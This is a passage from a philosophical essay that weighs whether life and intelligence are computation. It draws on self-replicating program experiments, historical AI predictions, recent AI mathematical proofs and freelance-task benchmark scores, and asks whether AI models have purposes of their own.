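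Part of his case comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked around 1950 what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. Von Neumann's answer was a set of instructions, a part that carries them out, and a part that copies them for the offspring. Biologists later found all three in cells, where DNA holds the instructions, ribosomes build proteins from them, and the enzyme DNA polymerase copies them.

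The ribosome fits even a strict definition of computation surprisingly well, because it transforms symbols by fixed rules. It reads a copy of the gene three letters at a time. The four letters form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets, and a nearly universal table assigns each one either an amino acid or a signal to stop.

Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues also ran a computer experiment. They filled thousands of 64-byte strings with random values, a few of which happened to be instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program, and separated them again. A program could overwrite parts of the joined string, including itself. Little happened for a long time. After millions of these runs, strings that copied themselves appeared and took over, though nobody had written a copying program or rewarded copying.

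This is good evidence that reproduction can arise from computation without a designer, but weaker evidence that life is nothing more than that. The strings copied themselves, but they didn't make the memory chips that held them or the electricity that kept the computer running, and the researchers fixed each string's length. A bacterium, by contrast, has to produce its own membrane. So the strings meet von Neumann's condition but not Maturana and Varela's.

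A second reply concedes that life is computation, but not that all computation is alive. A pocket calculator computes, and nobody thinks it is alive. Matsuda's defenders could then say that ordinary programs lack the kind of computation that maintains and reproduces itself. Premise 3 would survive in this form, but it would no longer contrast calculating with living, and an engineer could read it as a specification for what to build.

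Agüera y Arcas and Matsuda both think the way to understand intelligence is to start with life. The contents of Antikythera's online edition of Agüera y Arcas's *What is Intelligence?* include a section called "The Umwelt Within". So a reader can accept premise 2, the idea in Matsuda's subtitle, and then use it to argue that machine intelligence was to be expected.

### What machines can now do

Suzuki's preface on Keiso Biblio lists two predictions Simon and Newell made in 1958 besides those about chess and mathematics. They said that within ten years a computer would compose music that critics accepted as having high aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The psychology prediction still hasn't come true. The chess prediction came true in 1997, twenty-nine years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

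Dreyfus's 1972 forecast that AI would make hardly any further significant progress has fared worse. He said it applied only so far as the possibility of AI was an empirical question, a fair qualification that left the forecast open to refutation by later events. Simon and Newell were wrong about the speed of progress, but significant progress did continue, contrary to Dreyfus's forecast.

Dreyfus still has a partial defence. He was writing about programs that followed rules written by people, and AI advanced partly by abandoning that method. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to recognize a face. But a neural network still computes, so this defence doesn't help anyone who holds that computation itself is the obstacle.

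The mathematical prediction has now clearly come true. Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes AI proofs of major open problems, including OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture has a consequence for the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof therefore refutes the idea that calculating machines can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

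A sceptic could answer that mathematics hardly tests the frame problem because, like chess, it has rules that settle what counts as success. Paid freelance work is a better test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, which means the model still falls short on nearly three projects in five.

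The written brief for a freelance project gives the agent a good deal of information about what matters, but it also leaves a lot out, so the frame problem still arises. Boden wrote in 2016 that it would be very misleading to call the frame problem solved. Morioka noted in 2019 that some people expected deep learning to solve it, though it was unclear how far deep learning could go. Fable's score doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem in general. But if Matsubara was right that no limited agent, human or machine, can solve it in general, the useful question is how often an agent copes with it. On this kind of work, that rate has changed a great deal in a year.

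These results are strong evidence against any version of premise 3 that says computers can't perform well without being alive. Engineers got them from learning networks running on digital computers, with no metabolism and no slime mould. Nishigaki's claim that machines can't judge situations appropriately looks doubtful for the same reason. It is harder to show that Matsuda was wrong, because his publisher attributes no forecast to him. If he meant only that the machines of 2017 fell short, he was right at the time, but engineers have since made up much of the shortfall in performance without making the machines alive.

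The Remote Labor Index can't show whether a machine has purposes of its own, because each project begins with something a client wants. A human freelancer also works towards the client's goal, but she does it for money that she wants for reasons of her own. Ferraris (2024), in *Intelligence as a human life form*, argues that AI isn't true intelligence, only another of the tools that have long served human intelligence and its objectives. A score of 100 per cent would be compatible with either this view or its opposite, since doing everything a client asks doesn't rule out having purposes of one's own.

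Froese and Ziemke's point that an organism has to act in order to exist offers one way to look for a difference between organisms and AI models. A trained model is a file of numbers that stays on a disk whether or not anyone runs it. A company may delete a model that earns too little, so in a sense the model's survival depends on what it does. The same is true of a dairy cow, but she also has to digest her own food to stay alive. By this test, current models don't have purposes of their own. Whether the test is right depends on Jonas's doubtful step from needing something to having a purpose.

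Premise 4, about relying on machines for work that needs what they lack, applies only where having something at stake is part of the work. Kukita pointed out in 2017 that automation was spreading to emotional labour, such as teaching, caring and serving customers, and expected it to reach friendships and families. A patient may want a nurse who cares whether he recovers, and may feel cheated by a machine even if it does everything such a nurse would do. Kukita was also concerned that as machines shape more of people's decisions, including moral ones, it becomes less fair to blame those people heavily for the outcome. Blaming the machine instead achieves very little if it has nothing to lose.
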